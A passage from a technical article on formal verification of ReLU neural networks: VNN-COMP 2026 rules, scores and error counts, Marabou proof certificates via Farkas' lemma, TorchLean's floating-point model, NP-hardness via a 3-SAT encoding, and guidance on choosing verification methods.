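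In 2026 the input had to meet the specification exactly. The organisers ran it on an ordinary processor with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 and kept a tolerance of 10^-4 for the output only:

| Property | Input submitted | Output | Result under the 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 1.9 | (1, 0) | 2 | correct, and refutes any other tool's proof |
| y ≤ 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | full points, but cannot refute a proof |
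| y ≤ 2 | (1.00002, 0) | 2.00004 | incorrect, because the input is not allowed |

The tolerance protects tools that find a real counterexample close to the limit, where ONNX Runtime may compute a slightly different output.

The reference program also rounds, so a proof that is correct over the real numbers can still be marked incorrect. The earlier property "y < 2 when x1 is at most 1 − 2^-24" is true over the reals, but at x2 = 1 a binary32 program returns exactly 2. If one tool proved the property and another submitted that input, the organisers would count the proof as incorrect. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline results depend on the reference program. Using a fixed version of the program makes these results reproducible, which is probably the best a competition can do.

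### A certificate for one leaf

An unsat verdict comes with no counterexample to check by running the network. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, by Isac, Barrett and colleagues, therefore extends Marabou to produce proof certificates. A certificate follows the verifier's search tree. At each leaf, the verifier has fixed enough ReLU phases that the remaining linear constraints have no solution, and the certificate must prove that they have none.

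Farkas' lemma provides a way to prove that a set of linear constraints has no solution. It applies to linear equations, each written with zero on the right, whose variables all have a lower and an upper bound. Either some assignment satisfies all the equations and bounds, or there are multipliers, one per equation, such that the sum of the left-hand sides, each times its multiplier, is negative for every assignment within the bounds. Any solution would make this sum zero, so the multipliers prove that none exists.

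The branch-and-bound proof of y ≤ 2.5 had three leaves. In the leaf where both neurons are active, with p and q for the two ReLU outputs, the equations are:

x1 + x2 − a = 0

x1 − x2 − b = 0

a − p = 0

b − q = 0

p + q − y = 0

If every multiplier is 1, then x2, a, b, p and q all cancel and the sum is 2·x1 − y. Since x1 is at most 1 and a counterexample needs y ≥ 2.5, the sum is at most 2 − 2.5 = −0.5. The certificate for this leaf is just the list (1, 1, 1, 1, 1).

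In the leaf where a is inactive, p is 0 and q is at most 2, so p + q − y is again at most −0.5 and the last equation alone is enough. But the bound q ≤ 2 follows from b ≤ 2 and the ReLU, and the linear equations alone don't imply it. The certificate would therefore record it as a lemma, with the name of the rule used and the multipliers that justify b ≤ 2. The checker accepts only rules from a list agreed in advance.

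The checker first confirms that the root of the certificate's tree matches the query. It then confirms that each split covers both phases of one ReLU and that the multipliers at each leaf give a negative maximum. A tree without the case b ≤ 0 would not cover inputs such as (0, 1). The checker never has to divide, so it is numerically more stable than the verifier.

A certificate of this kind guards against errors in the verifier's solver, but it still concerns the real-valued network. In the example, the same multipliers can be made to cover the binary32 program. Rounding can put the first two equations off by up to 2u each and the last by up to 4u, so 2·x1 − y only has to be within 8u of zero. This is still impossible because the maximum of 2·x1 − y is −0.5. Marabou's equations contain no such error terms, so the user would have to add this step.

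### What Marabou's certificates cost

One run of Marabou can tighten thousands of bounds, and many of them aren't used in the final contradiction, so storing a proof of each would be wasteful. Marabou instead keeps two lists of multipliers for each variable, one justifying its current lower bound and the other its current upper bound. When a variable's lower bound rises above its upper bound, the difference between the two lists is the certificate for that leaf of the search tree.

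Isac and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu, with four properties on each of the 45 networks. Marabou returned unsat on 113 of the 180 queries, and the certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves, or about 13,000 per query. The check failed at 77 leaves, probably because of rounding in Marabou, while 97 of the 113 queries passed at every leaf. The SMT solver cvc5 then showed that none of the 77 leaves had a solution, in under 20 seconds each, so Marabou's verdicts were correct despite the errors in its certificates. In the later PICID experiments, cvc5 did not solve any whole ACAS Xu query, so the splitting had evidently made the leaf problems much easier.

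Producing the certificates increased running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them was usually much faster than solving the query. The true overhead is probably higher, because Isac and colleagues had to turn off the bound-tightening methods that their certificates did not yet support. Marabou simplifies each query before it starts recording the proof, so checking a certificate cannot reveal a mistake made at that stage.

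Certificates can also become very large, since the tree may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method that always produced short certificates would settle a major open problem by proving that NP = coNP. Certificates can still be shortened somewhat, because the verifier records many lemmas that the proof does not need. The best algorithm tested in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced certificate size by 37% to 82% on average and checking time by 30% to 88%.

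With certificates, as Cordeiro and colleagues put it, one has to verify only the checker instead of the whole verifier. Marabou's original checker was C++ code inside Marabou and used floating-point arithmetic, so it raised some of the same doubts as the verifier. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover. It comes with formal proofs of the mathematics it relies on, including its use of Farkas' lemma.

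### Proving a smaller network instead

Another way to shorten a certificate is to prove the property for a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac et al., 2025) proposes a two-part certificate for this. One part shows that this inclusion holds, and the other is an ordinary Marabou certificate for the smaller network.

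CORA produces the smaller network by removing neurons that have similar bounds and adding an interval to the next layer's bias to make up for them. In one example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and −5. Together they contribute between −0.55 and −0.45, so that interval can replace all three. The checker only has to recompute the interval and compare the remaining weights. Marabou can handle an interval bias by using two inequalities in place of one equation.

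Any fast verifier can search for a suitable smaller network, and the slower proof-producing mode is needed only after an unsat verdict. If the smaller network is too imprecise, the algorithm restores some detail and tries again. In the running example, replacing ReLU(b) with the interval [0, 2] gives only y ≤ 4, so the method would have to return to the original network. Elboher and colleagues expect shorter certificates on larger networks, but their paper describes work in progress, without an implementation or measurements.

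### What TorchLean proves about binary32

A certificate for the deployed network also needs a precise definition of floating-point arithmetic, such as the one in *TorchLean*. The table separates what TorchLean proves about binary32 from what it assumes:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Core operations in Lean's bit-level model of binary32 return the exact result, rounded | proved for runs without NaN, infinity or overflow |
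| Intervals computed with this model contain the real-valued result | proved for each operation |
| The processor's binary32 arithmetic agrees with the model | assumed or tested |
| Code on the graphics processor agrees with the model, including its order of additions | assumed or tested |

TorchLean can also check results from outside tools. In one format, a tool based on α,β-CROWN supplies bounds for every neuron, the slopes it used and, optionally, the phases it fixed. Lean repeats each step and accepts the result only if the bounds agree. The full branch-and-bound search of α,β-CROWN is not yet available in Lean.

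On 30 properties of digit classifiers, TorchLean's version of CROWN with optimised slopes proved 6 in about 14 seconds. An external α-CROWN program running on a graphics processor reported 13 in about 8 seconds, but TorchLean would accept those results only after replaying them. The paper calls the six results "Lean-verified", which is too strong if it suggests a bit-level proof. The replay used Lean's built-in floating-point numbers for speed, and Lean's kernel, the small program that checks its proofs, cannot verify calculations with those numbers.

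The bit-level model would close this gap, but it is extremely slow. In a separate experiment on a neural controller, one search stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python and about 1,212 seconds with the bit-level model.

### Planted counterexamples

Few verifiers produce certificates, so developers mostly test their tools on problems with known answers. On an ordinary benchmark, a false proof goes unnoticed if no other tool finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench avoids this with its planted counterexamples. VNN-COMP 2026 used a version with 60 properties of two networks:

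| Tool | Proofs | Valid counterexamples | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| N2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

SuperSimple's gradient attack found none of the planted points, so they are well hidden from a standard search. α,β-CROWN found most of them, although its developers also proposed the benchmark.

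On the competition's logic-puzzle benchmark, where 50 properties are true and 50 false, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 correctly.

### What the 2026 error counts include

Ladner and colleagues also list each tool's errors over the whole regular track, under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The count therefore includes both proofs that another tool refuted and counterexamples that were missing or failed the check. The last column comes from adding up the penalties on each benchmark.

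| Tool | Count | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks, including 661 on sentence classifiers |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classifiers, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classifiers, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | logic puzzles |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on shifted images of digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | image generators |
| CORA | 1 | logic puzzles |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

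The other five tools had none. Agate's developer found that a bug introduced just before submission had corrupted the tool's counterexamples, so many of the 955 were probably correct verdicts with unusable evidence.

NeuralSAT's 94 errors are harder to interpret. Other tools settled all 1,080 properties of the sentence classifiers, proving 418 and refuting 662. NeuralSAT received credit for 390 proofs, so at most 28 of its 86 errors on these classifiers can concern true properties. The other errors, at least 58, concern false properties that NeuralSAT either claimed to have proved or tried to refute with an input that failed the check. A false claim of proof would be a serious fault in the verifier, while a failed input is perhaps only a formatting problem, but the published totals do not show how many there were of each.

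A low error count is weak evidence that a verifier is sound. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the largest and smallest outputs, and returns unsat if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these unsat answers as unsound, yet the competition credited SobolBox with 204 proofs and recorded two errors. Most of those properties were presumably true, and no other tool supplied a counterexample for the rest.

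ACT's results on transformer-based image classifiers raise a similar question. ACT returned unsat on all 200 properties, while α,β-CROWN, the next best, proved 123. The benchmark's designers had already removed images for which an attack succeeded, and they warn that the remaining images may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT's answers may well be correct, but the competition provides no way to check them.

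ACT includes a quick test for one kind of error. It runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within its computed bounds. If a verifier wrongly gave neuron a in the example an upper bound of 1, the input (1, 1) would reveal the mistake, because a is 2 there.

Where a benchmark has known answers, Ladner and colleagues plan to explore using them as the ground truth. In the longer term, they want to require proofs for unsat verdicts. They cite the work on Marabou, the proposal by Elboher and colleagues, and *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* by NeuralSAT's developers, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer.

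## Network size, running time and the choice of method

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only two tools proved any properties on another benchmark, whose network has 275 parameters. Unless stated otherwise, the results in this section concern the idealised network over the real numbers.

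### A logic puzzle as a ReLU network

Verifying a ReLU network is at least as hard as 3-SAT, the clause problem in Katz and colleagues' proof. Every problem in the class NP translates into 3-SAT, and nobody knows an algorithm that solves all 3-SAT problems quickly. The SAT ReLU benchmark, which Manino designed for VNN-COMP, turns such problems into networks. Take the formula

(x1 or x2 or x3) and (not x1 or not x2 or x3),

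where 1 stands for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets one neuron, which outputs 1 if the clause is broken and 0 if it holds:

r1 = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2 − x3)

r2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − x3 − 1)

The network's first output is y1 = 1 − r1 − r2. If every input is 0 or 1, y1 equals 1 only when both clauses hold. But inputs can also take values between 0 and 1, so a second output, y2, is needed to detect these. Manino and colleagues use the expression x − ReLU(2x − 1), which equals x up to 0.5 and 1 − x above it, so it is zero only at 0 and 1. y2 is the sum of this expression over all three inputs, and the query is whether some input gives y1 ≥ 1 and y2 ≤ 0.

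| Input (x1, x2, x3) | r1 | r2 | y1 | y2 | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | breaks the first clause |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | breaks the second clause |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | solves the formula |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | not a true-or-false assignment |

The last row shows why y2 is necessary. Three variables allow eight clauses, one for each choice of which variables to negate, and a formula containing all eight has no solution. Yet at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) all eight clause neurons output 0, so y1 is 1. The construction in the original proof by Katz and colleagues would have accepted this input, which is the gap in that proof.

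The translation is quick, and the network has only a few neurons per clause and variable. A verifier that answered every query in time polynomial in the network's size would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which would prove P = NP. According to *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), verification is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard when the weights and biases are limited to zero, one negative value and one positive value.

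### Why the problem is no harder than NP

A problem belongs to NP if every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. For a sat verdict, Katz and colleagues proposed the counterexample itself, since running the network checks it. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this argument does not limit how many digits the counterexample needs. They instead use the ReLU phases as evidence, with one bit per neuron, and a linear program then determines whether some input with those phases violates the property. A standard theorem about linear programs implies that if a counterexample exists, there is also one of polynomial length.

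If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the number of phase combinations is also limited, so verification takes polynomial time however many weights the network has.

Unsat verdicts have no known evidence as short as a counterexample. The SAT ReLU results reflect this difference, as NNV and N2v found counterexamples to all 50 false properties but proved none of the 50 true ones.

Some queries are easy even though the problem is NP-complete. The formulas in this benchmark have up to 100 variables, and four tools answered all 100 queries. Bit-level verification is far more limited. On similar networks written in C, ESBMC solved only 16 of 96 queries, and none of those had more than eight variables.

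### What makes a query difficult

The figures in the table come from Ladner and colleagues. A query counts as solved if the tool received credit for a proof or a counterexample.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Tools that solved at least half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 of 18 | 4 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 of 32 | 9 |
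| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 | 6 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 | 6 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 | 3 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 | 11 |
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 | 2 |

Part of the variation comes from how the designers chose the queries. For the CIFAR-100 classifiers and the vision transformers, they removed images that simple linear bounds could already verify. The lattice networks are also easier than their size suggests, because most of their weights are zero.

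Unstable neurons matter more than parameters. Li and Nguyen's Relusplitter benchmark tests this directly by rewriting networks so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. A simple case shows the effect. If a neuron's pre-activation z lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is stable and outputs z. The expression

2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z)

also equals z, but both of its ReLUs are unstable. Bounding them separately gives an upper line that is at least 0.5 too high somewhere in the range, whatever slope the verifier chooses. Of the benchmark's 120 queries, which include some original networks, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all, while SuperSimple, which does not split, solved 52.

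The number of inputs determines whether a verifier can split the input set. Halving each of five input ranges four times produces about a million boxes, which is manageable, but halving each of 784 ranges once produces about 10^236.

The margin is the distance between the property's limit and the true maximum. In the example network, linear bounds give y ≤ 2 + s/2 on a square box of side s ≤ 1 in the corner (1, 1) of the input set. To prove y ≤ 2.01 with square boxes, a verifier has to halve both input ranges seven times near that corner, while splitting on phases still takes only three cases.

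Training affects several of these factors at once, which is why two digit classifiers with the same architecture took such different times to verify in the MIPVerify tests.

### The 2026 ranking

The regular track of VNN-COMP 2026 had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries in total. A tool earned 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each incorrect one. The organisers then scaled the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scored 100.

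| Place | Tool | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| 6 | CORA | 1055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1,776 |
| 7 | Bright | 1000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 2,048 |
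| 8 | N2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 1,558 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 1,378 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 559 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 254 |

The scaling gives small benchmarks a lot of weight. On 45 queries about traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. Those 14 extra answers were worth 38.9 points, more than half of the winner's overall lead. No tool proved any of the traffic-sign properties. Without penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored about 1,866 and finished ahead of PyRAT. Bright solved more queries than NNV or CORA but entered only 11 benchmarks.

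Kaulen and colleagues report that the top three in 2025 were α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created a new tool, Vibecheck, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning the AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. Vibecheck solved only 56 fewer queries than α,β-CROWN, which builds on research going back to 2018.

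This suggests that programming effort is no longer much of an obstacle to building a competitive verifier. Lack of expertise may still be, since Bak had already developed nnenum and helps organise the competition. The organisers recorded no errors for Vibecheck, though that is only weak evidence of soundness.

SuperSimple, a basic verifier that uses a gradient attack and linear bounds, solved 46% of the queries on a machine without a graphics processor. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs, so the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs. It solved 149 of the 150 queries on the malware classifiers, which suggests that this benchmark is now too easy to distinguish good verifiers from basic ones.

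### What the proofs about large networks cover

VGG16 has 138 million parameters and takes an image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values. Its 18 queries cover input changes ranging from a change to a single pixel to a slight change in every value. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, Vibecheck proved 16, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT proved 15 each.

Each proof covers only a small set of variations on one image, so the 18 proofs do not show that VGG16 is robust in general. When only a few input values can change, or all of them only slightly, most neurons probably stay in one phase, and the verifier has few cases to check.

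The networks in the MetaRoom benchmark recognise indoor objects and have up to 7.4 million parameters. The properties allow for small camera movements, typically up to a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties and refuted six, but a robot's camera will usually move much further than these limits.

Proofs about small networks can cover a much larger range of inputs. In the cersyve benchmark, a verifier must determine whether a safety condition for a control system holds in every state within the stated bounds. Its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters, and three tools solved all 12 queries.

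### Networks trained to be verifiable

Certified training makes networks easier to verify by including computed bounds in the training objective. For a new VNN-COMP benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method that combines losses from attacked images and from interval bounds. α,β-CROWN then ran on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. In the table, ε is the largest allowed change to each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

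| Data set and ε | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

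In total, 2,994 of the 60,000 queries remained unsolved. These timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

The undecided cases make it hard to compare networks. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network is robust on 66.04% to 72.62% of the images and the wide network on 60.28% to 74.61%, so either could be more robust.

Surprisingly, the wide network had far fewer timeouts at the larger ε, probably because training for larger changes forces more neurons to be stable. That training also lowered accuracy by nearly 28 percentage points.

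Faster hardware would help only gradually. In the worst case, a computer 1,000 times as fast could explore only about ten more levels of splitting in the same time.

The competition used 60 of these queries, deliberately including many hard ones, and set an average time limit of six minutes. α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool, but no proofs.

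### Choosing a method

A gradient attack followed by linear bounds is a sensible first step for any ReLU network, because it is fast and may prove or disprove the property. If it does neither, the choice of the next method depends on how many inputs can vary and which arithmetic the proof has to cover.

For ordinary binary32 deployment, a real-arithmetic proof with a rounding margin is usually the most practical option, because allowing for rounding made few proofs fail in most of Murray's tests. Verifying the code itself is more realistic for microcontrollers, which usually run small networks. Tools such as onnx2c and keras2c can convert a trained network into a self-contained C program to verify.

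| Situation | Method | Arithmetic covered | Size reached | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few inputs, such as a controller | Bound propagation, splitting the input ranges | Real numbers; binary32 with a rounding margin | All 186 ACAS Xu queries, with five inputs and 300 ReLUs | Too many boxes when the margin is small |
| Large image network | Gradient attack, then branch and bound on a graphics processor | Real numbers; binary32 with a rounding margin | 138 million parameters, for small input sets | Timeout when many neurons are unstable |
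| Low-precision deployment | Integer programming or bit-vectors for fixed-point networks | The exact fixed-point arithmetic | Two hidden layers of 256 neurons with 8-bit numbers | Timeout; for binary16, rounding bounds larger than the margin |
| Microcontroller code | Software verifier applied to the C program | binary32, in the order the program specifies | Usually one small layer; sometimes two hidden layers of at least 64 neurons | Timeout, lack of memory or a false alarm |
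| Untrusted supplier | Fixed hardware and software, and a margin larger than a rounding bound that holds for any order of addition | The approved format and environment | Small image classifiers trained to have low Lipschitz constants | No proof for many honest networks, because the bounds are too loose |
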